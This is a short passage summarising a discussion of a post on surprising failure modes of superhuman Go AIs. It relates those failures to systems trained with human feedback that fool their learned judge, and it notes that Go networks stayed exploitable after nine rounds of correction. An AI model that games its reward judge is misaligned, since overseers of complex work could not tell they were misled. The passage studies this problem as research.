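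In the discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, one reader doubted that this was a serious problem, because when the system finds a way to fool the judge, people can label some of the misleading examples and retrain the judge. Blind spots would then require people to supply more examples, but wouldn't make the method fail.

Gleave mostly agreed about ordinary training from human feedback. At worst, the system would keep moving from one trick to the next and never become useful, which would probably not be very dangerous. But Gleave thought the number of examples needed could be enormous, and was more worried about work too complex for people to evaluate, because they couldn't tell when the judge had been fooled.

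The later Go experiments give both sides some support. Correcting the defended network after each new attack took few resources, but after nine rounds of correction it was still open to another attack. The rules of Go also always determine who won, so every successful trick eventually shows up as a loss. An overseer of complex work would lack that advantage.
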